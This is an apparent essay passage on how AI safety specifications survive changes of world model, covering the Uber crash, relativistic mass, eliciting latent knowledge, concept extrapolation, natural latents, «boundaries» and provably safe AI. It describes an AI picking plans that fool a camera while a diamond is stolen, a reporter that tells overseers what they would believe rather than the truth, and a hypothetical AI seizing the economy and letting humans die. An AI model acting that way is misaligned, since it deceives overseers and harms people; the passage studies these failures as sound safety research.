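Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then its engineers had changed the software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and so that it kept an object's history when reclassifying it. The company simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, although the engineers already knew which situation the new version had to handle.

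### How far the cases generalise

These cases can't establish how often models are incomplete. The Tempe crash is known because somebody died, and Fonseca and colleagues were looking for faults. Still, their study is the closest of these cases to a fair sample, because they chose leading verified systems rather than systems that had already failed. They found false assumptions about the surroundings in two of the three systems, though they warn against generalising from so few systems and bugs. Their findings, together with the gap in seL4's model that was known from the start, suggest that incomplete models are common even when careful people write them.

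People made all the repairs. They knew what the requirements were for, so once somebody pointed out the clock, the duplicate packet or the jaywalker, they could work out what to add. For seL4, proving the new requirement has taken far longer than proposing it. Nobody tried to have software rewrite the requirement in any of these cases, so they are not evidence that software can't do it.

Each model also covered only a narrow domain, and the revisions mostly added to it while keeping the existing terms. "Memory", "packet" and "pedestrian" kept much the same meaning, and only the seL4 policies had an important term split into several. The cases are therefore better evidence about refining a model than about replacing its basic concepts.

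## When old concepts have no exact counterpart

Physicists have already made one replacement of this kind. In Newton's mechanics, every body has a single mass. Special relativity has two quantities that could take its place. A body's rest mass, m, is the same at every speed, while its relativistic mass, γm, grows as the body moves faster. Here γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light.

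The philosopher Hartry Field discussed this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newtonians meant by "mass", and that the word "partially refers" to both.

Suppose a laboratory's safety specification, written in Newton's terms, requires every body to have a mass below 1.1 kg, and a 1 kg body travels at 0.6 of the speed of light. Then

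γ = 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25

The body's rest mass is 1 kg, which is within the limit, and its relativistic mass is 1.25 kg, which is not. Relativity predicts everything the body will do, but no prediction settles whether it meets the specification. That depends on what the limit was for:

- If a shelf has to hold the body once it has stopped, the rest mass matters.
- If a magnet has to bend the path of a charged body, the relativistic mass matters, because the bend depends on the momentum, γmv.
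- If a shield has to absorb the impact, neither mass will do. Newton's formula for the energy, ½mv², gives 0.18 mc² with the rest mass and 0.225 mc² with the relativistic mass put in its place. The correct figure is 0.25 mc².

We can't tell from past decisions which reading the people who wrote the limit needed. At 300 metres per second the two masses differ by about one part in two trillion, so engineers would have approved and rejected the same bodies under either reading of the old limit.

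The historian of science Thomas Kuhn concluded more broadly from such cases that some older theories and their successors have no common language into which both can be fully translated. He held that professional translators can still do their work, but that nobody can write a manual that specifies, for each context, which words can replace which without changing the truth of what is said. A translation map such as de Blanc's φ is such a manual. If Kuhn was right, a program that applies φ can fail even where a physicist can successfully explain Newton to students.

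AI safety researchers have nevertheless proposed several ways of finding a translation.

### Training a network to translate

One proposal is to train a neural network to translate between the old concepts and the new model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show next. The AI chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. It might therefore choose a plan that ends with the diamond stolen but the camera still showing it, perhaps because somebody has put a picture in front of the lens. To predict that video, the predictor must have represented the theft somewhere in its calculations.

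So the builders add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter is a neural predicate for a model that nobody wrote by hand. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, summed up the core difficulty in its announcement as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

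People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that would do equally well on those cases.

The first is a *direct translator*. Suppose the predictor stores what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and converts its position into a human category, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack".

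The second is a *human simulator*. It uses only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases, people know what happened, so their beliefs are true. The two reporters therefore give identical answers and get identical scores, and more examples of the same kind will not distinguish them. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. After training, the two reporters give different answers in exactly the cases that matter, where the diamond is gone and nobody can tell from the video.

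In the warehouse, a human simulator would turn the specification "nobody is in the robot's cell" into "nobody watching the recordings would think someone is in the robot's cell". A verifier could prove the second statement even if a person were crouching behind a pallet in the cell, where the recordings don't show them.

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it fails. The builder first proposes better training data, in which a person operates the vault, tampers with the camera, and then labels the result. If the camera has a hundred software weaknesses, the operator might exploit one that an observer doesn't check, so the observer finds nothing wrong. Training would penalize a simulator of that observer, but not a better simulator that checks all hundred weaknesses. The better simulator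 would fail later, when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

Next, the builder lets AI assistants do science and teach people the results. The breaker replies that training a network might take far fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge through science, in which case people with the same resources would never catch up. If people instead adopted whichever model predicts best, that model might have no variables for diamonds or robbers. They would then be unable to label anything except the video itself, which would leave the builder with the original problem.

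The remaining ideas change what the training favours. A penalty on complexity might help, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator is more like a dictionary. However, the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows, and the model of human reasoning doesn't. Penalising reporters that wait for the final video fails if, for example, a robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter that answers early can conclude that the diamond will either stay or appear to stay, so it answers that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about limiting the reporter's computing time, because they could not rule out a dataset on which honest translation would be the fastest way to get the right answers.

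ARC expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. It also ran a prize for new ideas, and at least one entry failed because of a counterexample, as the builder's proposals had. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a human simulator uses only the video. But a bad reporter can also get this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the situations that fit the video to describe.

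Even a complete solution to eliciting latent knowledge would not settle how to apply the mass limit. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to a "narrow" version of the problem, in which a reporter fails only if its answer is unambiguously wrong. Whether the diamond has left the room has an unambiguous answer, but whether the body's mass is below 1.1 kg becomes a border case once mass has split into two quantities. A direct translator could still help a great deal by reporting the body's speed and both of its masses to the people who have to decide.

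### Learning several readings, then asking

Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues start by assuming that old goals will be ambiguous. They use the term *model splintering* for what happens when concepts that used to work stop fitting a changed world, and they call the remedy *concept extrapolation*. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define it as extending a concept safely from a narrow training context to a more general one. In a podcast interview, AXRP's episode 18 (2022), Armstrong places changes of ontology at one end of a continuum that also includes much smaller changes, such as moving to an unfamiliar place.

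In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the remedy on a video game. A character starts at the left of each level, has to avoid monsters and lava, and earns a reward for collecting a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" are the same goal. In the test levels the coin can be anywhere, and the agent gets no reward information.

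An agent trained in the standard way on 100,000 levels learned to go right. In one test level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it. It collected the coin in 59.13% of the 50,000 test levels, but only because the coin was often in its path. A crude program that moved right at random collected it in 55.50%.

Armstrong and colleagues gave a second agent the first 50 time steps of play from each of 50 new levels, without rewards. Their algorithm, called ACE, compared these pictures with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be going right and getting the coin. They then tried two ways of using them:

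| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person picked | 71.70% |

The person only had to choose between two pictures, one typical of each candidate goal. With this single bit of information, the agent did more than six percentage points better than when it pursued both goals at once. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is a strong claim to base on one game. The only change in the game was that the coin no longer lay by the right-hand wall, while the pictures and possible moves stayed the same. The experiment therefore tested a choice between interpretations of a goal, but not the further difficulty of a new set of states.

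The 2023 paper does not explain ACE, which was proprietary. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for images and text. Suppose every labelled photo of a husky has snow in it. A program trains several classifiers that must all fit the labels. It also gives them unlabelled photos, finds those on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those photos. One classifier may end up detecting huskies and another snow. A few labelled photos of huskies on grass are then enough to pick the right one. Daniels and colleagues say that the original labels could not do this, because when two concepts always occur together the correct generalisation is "fundamentally underspecified".

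They also report competitive results on a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, a problem close to that of the rigged camera. This is some experimental progress on ARC's question, for cases where researchers have a suitable dataset.

To use the method, people must set a lower bound on how often the concepts give different labels in the unlabelled data. With the bound at 10%, ACE outperformed competing methods when the true rate was 10%, but its advantage shrank as the rate rose. With the bound at 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above and poorly at lower ones. Daniels and colleagues offer a way to estimate the rate without labels. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that methods of this family depend heavily on how well the learning algorithm suits the unlabelled data. In standard tests, using the second-best algorithm lowered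 accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and learning more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

For the mass limit, ACE would need recordings of bodies moving at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. With those, it might well produce one classifier that follows rest mass and another that follows relativistic mass. It would not produce anything useful from a laboratory's past records, because nothing in them moved fast enough for the two masses to be told apart. A person would still have to pick one classifier, and would need to know about the shelf or the magnet to do so.

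### Concepts that two models are bound to share

Alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the underlying difficulty the pointers problem. People care about things like trees and friends, which are latent (hidden) variables in the models they use to explain what they see. Someone else's model may use different variables to explain the same observations. The problem is how a goal can refer to trees in a model that may have no variable for them.

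Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist, even before anyone has seen the other model. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation.** Once the latent variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls, because somebody who knows the bias learns nothing about the second set from the first.
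- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant in a photograph, since almost any small patch of the bicycle shows it.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is called *natural*. The paper's central theorem is that any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines any variable that is redundant in them. So if Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant, Alice's is a function of Bob's.

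In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's variable is fixed. Alice's variable can still be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two results are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so Alice's variable has just one value for each value of Bob's.

Conversely, suppose Alice wants to be sure that her mediating variable is a function of Bob's, knowing only that his mediates too. Hers must then also be redundant, which makes it a natural latent. Bob might use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂.

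One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is temperature, the concept that de Blanc's agent lost. Widely separated parts of a gas at equilibrium all have the same temperature, and once it is known, knowing the details of one part helps predict almost nothing about the others. Let X₁ and X₂ be the readings of thermometers in two corners of the room. The classical and quantum models make the same predictions about these readings, and each reading very nearly fixes the temperature. If the quantum model has variables that explain why the two thermometers agree, those variables must very nearly determine the temperature, even if the model contains no classical atoms. This is much more encouraging than de Blanc's example suggested, but the theorem only shows that a function from those variables to temperature exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that finding it will be hard.

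A safety predicate doesn't have to be a full natural latent, because the theorem requires only redundancy on Alice's side. For example, the predicate might be "a person is in the robot's cell", with X₁ and X₂ being pictures from cameras at opposite ends of the aisle. This predicate does not mediate between the pictures, since both also show the colour of the person's jacket. But if each picture alone shows whether someone is there, any new model whose variables fully explain what the pictures have in common must determine the predicate. Engineers writing a specification could therefore choose predicates that several independent sensors can each detect.

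There are three difficulties with relying on it.

The first concerns rare events. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem then bounds the remaining uncertainty about Alice's variable. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of a thousand. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads were in the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then shows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. That is a good result for a coin, but a person enters the robot's cell with a probability of only 0.001 per step, so somebody who knows nothing else about a given step has just 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether a person enters. A bound of 0.12 bits would therefore allow a translation that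 always outputs "nobody there".

The second is that some concepts are not redundant in any pair of observations, and many pairs have no interesting natural latent. A ban on causing somebody distress that they hide well would be hard to translate into a new world model for this reason.

The third is the domain, because the theorem applies only to observations on which the two models agree. Newtonian mass is natural over slow experiments, where each push of a body reveals the same mass, and both of relativity's masses reproduce it almost perfectly. But Newton and Einstein disagree about fast bodies, so the theorem guarantees a translation only at low speeds, where there is no need to choose between relativity's two masses.

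One could widen the range by letting X₁ be a push on the body at low speed and X₂ a push at high speed, each recorded with the body's speed. Either observation then determines the rest mass, but X₁ alone does not determine the body's later relativistic mass. This test therefore favours the rest mass, which is what most physicists now mean by "mass", although an engineer using a bending magnet still needs the relativistic mass.

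### Do different models learn the same concepts?

A guarantee matters less if models tend to share concepts anyway, and Wentworth and Lorell think they largely do. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things the word might mean. Researchers have found many apparently human concepts inside neural networks. Practitioners have merged separately trained networks with some success. In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued that modern networks are converging on common internal representations.

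In experiments by Daniels and colleagues, classifiers only had to disagree with one another on new data, which they could have done in countless arbitrary ways. Across several image and text datasets, they tended to settle on concepts that people recognise. But the researchers had built or chosen each dataset around two clear human concepts, which made those concepts the obvious basis for disagreement.

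However, networks often use a concept that people didn't intend. Daniels and colleagues cite networks that recognise huskies by the snow and objects by their texture instead of their shape. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, the standard agent pursued the right-hand wall instead of the coin. These cases show that the network acted on a different concept, but not that it lacked the human one. ACE identified the coin as the goal using the same training levels plus some pictures.

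Christiano and colleagues worried less about an AI that discovers new physics than about "messy" mismatches, where a model's internal variables correspond to nothing a human would call a concept. They noted in 2021 that large language models contain some structures people can recognise and many they can't, and that the mismatch might get worse as models surpass human abilities.

Most of the favourable evidence concerns ordinary cases. It suggests that a future world model will probably contain something close to the concept "person", and that engineers who look for it will probably find it. However, a safety specification also depends on how the model treats unusual cases. Two models could identify the same people in a billion photographs and still differ on whether a driver enclosed in a forklift's cab counts as a person.

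### Forbidding every doubtful state

A utility function can tolerate small translation errors, such as one that keeps a room slightly too warm. It can also tolerate averaging. In the video game, the agent that pursued the average of two goals did better than the one that pursued the wrong goal.

The average of the two masses is a poor quantity to limit. A body with a rest mass of 0.97 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.2125 kg. The average is 1.091 kg, which is below the limit of 1.1 kg, but if the limit protects the magnet, the relativistic mass is the relevant one, and it exceeds the limit by 10%. Rare translation errors also matter more when a planner searches through many actions for one that satisfies the specification, because it may find the few states that the translation gets wrong, just as the AI in the vault might find the plan that fools the camera.

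A safety specification needs a translation that errs only toward forbidding too much. Every state that its authors would have forbidden must stay forbidden, while forbidding some harmless states as well is less serious. The obvious way to get this is a conservative translation, which permits a state only if every candidate reading permits it. If the verifier proves that a system satisfies both readings of the mass limit, the system satisfies the one the authors needed, without anyone having to find out which it was.

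Relativistic mass is never smaller than rest mass, so for the limit of 1.1 kg the conservative translation amounts to using the relativistic mass. Its cost depends on speed:

| Speed (fraction of c) | γ | Limit on rest mass, first reading only | Limit on rest mass, both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.1 kg | 1.094 kg |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.1 kg | 0.88 kg |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 1.1 kg | 0.48 kg |
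| 0.99 | 7.09 | 1.1 kg | 0.16 kg |

In an ordinary workshop, the loss is far too small to measure. In the laboratory, however, a 1 kg body may not go faster than about 0.42 of the speed of light. If the limit concerned only the shelf, it rules out higher speeds unnecessarily.

Satisfying both readings can also be impossible. Suppose the specification requires a mass between 0.95 kg and 1.1 kg, because the body also serves as a counterweight. To satisfy both readings, the rest mass must be at least 0.95 kg and the relativistic mass below 1.1 kg. No body moving faster than about half the speed of light can do both. If a body is already moving faster than that when the new specification takes effect, it violates the specification whatever its mass, and the specification provides no way to tell which violation is least harmful. A car on a motorway is in a similar position if its developers adopt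 a cautious rule that forbids both driving on and stopping.

The conservative translation can forbid more states as the number of doubtful terms grows. Suppose a specification has 20 terms, and the readings of each term disagree in 5% of states, independently of the others. Only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of states are then free of doubt. If a state is forbidden whenever any term is in doubt, the translation could forbid the other 64%, on top of whatever the specification was meant to forbid. People who work with such a system will be tempted to drop readings from the list.

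Asking the people who wrote the specification often takes much less effort. One question about the shelf and the magnet would remove the doubt about mass, as one choice between two pictures did in the video game. A team could start with the conservative translation and ask about the terms where that translation loses the most, preferably before the people who wrote the specification leave.

Conservative translation is also only as good as its list of readings. Suppose whoever set the limit wanted to protect the shield, and calculated with Newton's formula that it could just absorb a 1.1 kg body at 0.6 of the speed of light. That body's energy would be ½ × 1.1 × 0.36, or 0.198 in units where c is 1. At that speed, a body with a rest mass of just under 0.88 kg meets the limit under both readings. But by the relativistic formula it carries about 0.88 × 0.25, or 0.22, which is 11% more than the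 shield can absorb.

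## Specifications written to outlast a change of model

Translation begins only after the model has changed, and as the shield showed, even a cautious translation can miss the interpretation that matters. Some researchers want to avoid translation altogether by writing the specification in terms that every future model is bound to share, such as the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings, the laws of physics, or computations.

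### Boundaries

Dalrymple hoped that a property about boundaries would survive "alien and shifting predictive ontologies". Writing as davidad (2022), he conceded in *Reframing inner alignment* that if a neural network has learned to predict the world, nobody can specify a goal in terms of its internal states without first identifying what those states refer to. But he thought a specification about boundaries might at least imply that nobody gets killed.

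The usual way to define a boundary is with a *Markov blanket*. Suppose the warehouse robot beeps, and a worker hears it and steps aside. The beep affects her only through her ears. Once we know what sound reached her and what was going on in her head, learning whether the robot beeped doesn't help us predict what she does next. Her senses and outward actions form a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside independent of each other.

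Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, turns this into a definition. He divides the state of the world at each time *t* into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", is the inside of the living system, such as the worker's thoughts and organs.
- P, the passive boundary, contains the features that the environment mainly controls, such as what she sees and hears.
- A, the active boundary, contains the features that the viscera mainly control, such as her speech and movements.
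- E is the environment, meaning everything else.

He then measures the "infiltration" of the environment into her at each step:

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

This conditional mutual information is the number of bits that knowing the environment adds to a prediction of her next thoughts and actions, for somebody who already knows V, A and P. Critch averages the values across steps or takes the largest. The result is zero for the beep. It is positive if the robot shoves her from behind, because her next movement then depends on the robot in a way that her senses and thoughts don't account for.

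*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plainer account of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. A safety specification could set a limit on infiltration for each person in the model. The formula for infiltration doesn't refer to atoms, cells or centimetres, so any probabilistic model can be used to calculate it, provided somebody has worked out which of the model's variables make up V, A, P and E.

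One difficulty is that bits don't measure harm. Suppose that at each step the environment determines whether the worker dies, with a one in a thousand chance of death. The infiltration is then 0.011 bits. If the environment instead determines whether she catches a cold, with a chance of one in ten, the infiltration is 0.469 bits, about 41 times as much. A limit strict enough to rule out the risk of death would therefore also rule out the risk of a cold. Engineers could give death a greater weight, but then they would have to define death for every model, and they were trying to avoid terms that need such definitions.

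The value can also change when a model gains detail. A bullet travelling at 400 metres per second crosses two millimetres of skin in five microseconds. In a model with one-second steps, the bullet is in the environment at one step and inside the worker at the next, which counts as infiltration. Suppose a better model has one-microsecond steps, and P describes everything in the thin layer of space that her skin occupies. The bullet spends several steps in that layer. The full state of the layer is then enough to predict the wound without knowing about the gun, so the infiltration could fall almost to zero.

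The bullet example suggests that the resolution of the time steps is crucial, at least if infiltration alone defines a violation, though Critch writes that he doesn't think it is. His full definition of a living system also requires the system to keep making decisions that preserve it, and a bullet would stop the worker from doing so. But to use this requirement, engineers would need to describe how the worker makes decisions, and that description is already a large part of a model of a person.

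### Finding the person inside the boundary

V, A, P and E are functions of the state of the world, so someone has to supply new ones whenever the set of states changes. They do the same job as de Blanc's φ, so the formula can stay the same, but translation is still needed.

Living things also move, but a Markov blanket is a fixed set of a model's variables. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* summarises an objection by Demski, an alignment researcher, about a grasshopper that may hop left or right. Suppose the variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time. A blanket that surrounds both possible paths includes some empty air, and one that surrounds only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be misses some of the grasshopper.

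Demski later withdrew the objection, and three other researchers had disagreed with it from the start. A commenter under *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* says we can build the blanket from new variables that follow the grasshopper wherever it goes, such as the temperature of its surface, instead of using the model's own variables. The commenter admits that the details are tricky. The proposal seems a good answer to the mathematical problem, but defining "the grasshopper's surface" requires a rule that picks out the grasshopper in every state of the model, and the equivalent rule for a person is the translation of "person".

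This translation is at least smaller than the one for "harm", and software might help with it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests searching for blankets by causal discovery, which infers from data what affects what, but leaves open whether this would work. A search would also find far too many boundaries. Critch's own examples include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders, so someone would have to choose which to protect.

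Some of those choices are hard even with a familiar model. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, and how much alcohol one person can give another before it counts as a boundary violation.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* makes a more general criticism of work on active inference, a theory of living systems that also relies on these blankets. It argues that Markov blankets began as a tool for reasoning within a statistical model, and that researchers later confused this use with a second one, in which blankets are physical boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. If a blanket belongs to the model, a new model may have different blankets, and a specification about blankets is no safer than any other when the model changes.

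By February 2024, Dalrymple seems to have been relying less on boundaries to carry over to an alien ontology. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue, he says he mainly intends for humans to help create the ontology that describes particular objects, and boundaries could then be a layer of interpretation on top of it. He also considers building the concept into the "meta-ontology", the language in which people and AI systems write their models, so that those models are more likely to contain beings that matter morally. On either plan, people who can read the model can look for the worker in it themselves.

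He is also dissatisfied that the definition assumes a single clock for the whole world, which he calls "clearly inadequate". He prefers a partial order, which records only which events causally precede others. Critch acknowledges that his definition leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics but doubts that this makes it useless. The definition was supposed to outlast other models, but it may need revising too.

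Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* describes an April 2024 workshop on the mathematics of boundaries. After one talk, a small group wrote down every key word and symbol the speaker had used and discovered that each of them had been translating these into a different mathematical framework. The attendee who wrote the account had wanted to negotiate the meanings of "boundary" and "boundary violation", but the group was still negotiating those of "system" and "dynamics".

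The account recommends that organisers of a future workshop settle the basic terms in advance, and it offers definitions of "interface", "system" and "interaction". It lists state space, time and "part of the system" among the ideas that still need defining. Critch's definition relies on all three. Mathematicians can often translate exactly between their frameworks, so this disagreement was milder than the one between Newton and Einstein, but it still counts against the hope that every model will share these terms.

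### Harms that cross no boundary

A specification about boundaries also does not cover some harms. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Dalrymple as saying that such a specification could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the Markov blanket. He accepts this gap because he aims only to rule out catastrophes.

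A commenter on the compilation describes a more worrying case. An AI takes over the whole economy and waits until humans can no longer run it themselves. Then it stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everybody dies without the AI having crossed anyone's boundary. (The compilation's author replies that this would be a violation if the AI had promised to support people, but then the specification has to cover promises too.)

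The opposite mistake is to forbid something harmless. A surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through the patient's skin, and a specification that protected boundaries too strictly would forbid the operation. Dalrymple thinks "boundary protocols", rules by which people can consent to having a boundary crossed, would solve this, but he doesn't yet see how to express them mathematically.

### Physics as the common base

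Physics is a more obvious candidate for something that all models share. Engineers could keep using convenient models of warehouses or cells and prove that each one is a sound abstraction of physical law. This would reduce the number of translations needed between models. A team that needs to compare any two of its ten models may need 45 pairwise maps, but ten are enough if each model has a map to the same physics.

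In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) mention an attack that shows why engineers might want a specification to describe the physical hardware. The attacker hides a capacitor, which stores electric charge, in a computer chip. A rarely used instruction charges it, and eventually it opens a back door. A proof that models the chip as zeros and ones would not cover this attack, because the model doesn't contain the capacitor. They therefore propose "provably compliant hardware", whose guarantees apply to the physical device.

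They start from the idea that any physical system can be approximated as a classical or quantum computation. They list bounding the error of that approximation, and working out what it means for the device's behaviour, among the field's challenges, and suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly imagine a fluid model built on a model of molecules, which is built on a model of atoms, and name the immense amount of computation as one of the main challenges.

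The model of physics used by de Blanc's agent changed, and such a model could change again. To address this, Dalrymple and colleagues require the system to stay within conditions where today's theories are accurate. Quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to contemporary AI systems.

The rule is a useful defence because people can apply it without knowing what the next theory will be. Suppose engineers in 1800 had added to their mass limit that no body may move faster than the planet Mercury, since they had checked Newton's laws only up to about that speed. Mercury travels at about 47 kilometres per second. At that speed, relativity's two masses differ by about one part in 80 million, so the ambiguity in "mass" would never have mattered. The rule also prevents the system from doing anything physically new, which would rule out some experiments but very little warehouse work.

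No such rule helps with "person". The laws of physics contain no term for a person, and a person is an arrangement of more than 10²⁷ atoms, some of which are replaced every day. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in a footnote. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics can't show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data. So a discovery in biology, like the new route to a toxin in the DNA screening example, can change what a specification should forbid without any change in the laws of physics.

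Engineers might try to avoid the problem with a purely physical stand-in for harm, such as a limit on how much energy the robot's impacts may have. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that stand-ins that work in normal situations can fail once a system optimises for them, which is known as Goodhart's law. A robot could respect the energy limit and still harm somebody by pressing them slowly against a shelf.

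Tegmark and Omohundro mostly choose specifications that don't mention people. They answer the objection that nobody knows how to specify "Don't harm humans" by arguing that provable safety can still achieve a lot where specifications are easy to write, for instance in cybersecurity. They suggest an AI that stops working after a certain date, or one that runs only in permitted places. These rules should survive revision well, since a better theory of chemistry or psychology would hardly affect how the hardware enforcing them determines the date or its location.

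Another proposal is "provable meta-contracts", which are rules for changing other rules, such as a voting procedure. A meta-contract could determine who may rewrite a specification after the world model has changed, but whoever rewrites it would still have to work out what the new version should forbid.

### Statements about every possible world

The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models is to have no model at all and to prove that the specification holds in every possible world. Nobody can then object that the model is wrong. However, this limits what people can specify, as three statements about the warehouse robot show:

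| Statement | What a proof has to describe |
|---|---|
| The program never commands a speed above 1 metre per second | The program |
| The robot never moves faster than 1 metre per second | The program, the motor and the floor |
| The robot never hits anybody | The program, the motor, the floor and the people in the aisle |

The statement about speed commands holds however the engineers revise their model of the aisle. They could also prove that the program commands a stop whenever its scanner reports an obstacle within two metres. But the statement about hitting people does not hold in every possible world, because in some of them a person runs into the robot before it can stop. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest mixing levels within one system. Engineers might achieve the highest level for their sensors, but not for social phenomena.

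Even statements about a program depend on the vocabulary chosen to express them. The confidentiality property proved for seL4 had no term for time, so a proof covering every program that could run on the kernel could still have left every timing channel open.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for insisting on proofs. By this theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. They conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find a way to do so. "Model" here has its meaning from logic, which is any structure that satisfies a given list of axioms, and people choose both the axioms and their vocabulary.

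The argument works well for a computer, because it has finitely many states and axioms can describe it completely. Axioms about a warehouse will leave a lot open, so a property may lack a proof only because the axioms also fit some other warehouse, where forklifts can pass through walls. And if the axioms have no term for radiation, people can prove everything they can state and still not have covered radiation.

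### Goals about computations

A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil can do the same sum, though they have little in common physically. So a goal that refers only to computations might survive any change in the model of physics. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) presents a theory of agents that makes such goals possible.

In their theory, each hypothesis covers both what various computations output and what physical state the world is in. Hypotheses can use different kinds of physical state, so an agent can weigh a world made of classical atoms against a quantum one. For each hypothesis, a mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* determines which computations the physical universe runs. The agent's goal depends on those computations, so it applies to both worlds without φ.

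Roughly, the transform checks whether the physical state depends on the result of the computation. Suppose somebody asks a calculator whether 8,051 is a prime number. If the display would read "yes" in case the number is prime and "no" in case it isn't, the universe is running the test. If somebody has painted "no" on the display, it reads the same in both cases, so the calculator isn't running anything. (The number is 83 × 97, so the painted display happens to be right.)

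This check makes sense only if the agent keeps both answers open. The theory therefore replaces single probabilities with something like credal sets, which is what makes it "infra-Bayesian". With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform breaks down and more or less implies that every program is always running.

The theory would let an agent avoid de Blanc's crisis if the agent's goal were about computations. It doesn't help with the goals that started the discussion, because neither the temperature of a room nor a diamond is a computation. A person's mind may be a computation, and a safety specification could require certain minds to go on running. But somebody would then have to define "person" in terms of programs, which raises the same problem as defining it in terms of particles.

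The theory also restricts which goals an agent can have. Its monotonicity principle means, roughly, that running an additional computation can never make things worse. Kosoy considers the principle's apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knows of requires accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. The principle is especially awkward for safety specifications, which mostly forbid things. For example, a ban on simulating a mind in agony treats an additional computation as making things worse.

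In a 2025 reply to a critical review of her research programme, Kosoy argued that our confusion about ontological crises shows that we don't know the right "type signature" of values. In programming, a function's type signature specifies the kinds of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. Kosoy thinks we can't properly discuss aligning an AI's values with our own until we know what kind of thing values apply to. This is her main reason for studying ontological crises, rather than fear that an AI will have one and misbehave.

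Guaranteed-safe AI has chosen a type signature for its specifications, since ψ applies only to models with one fixed set of states. If Kosoy is right, choosing those states is a much more fundamental decision than choosing a convenient level of detail. Engineers can reasonably reply that a warehouse robot doesn't need the right type signature for all human values, only one that can express people getting hit, though this reply gets weaker as a system's possible effects spread beyond one building.

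### Goals made only of mathematics

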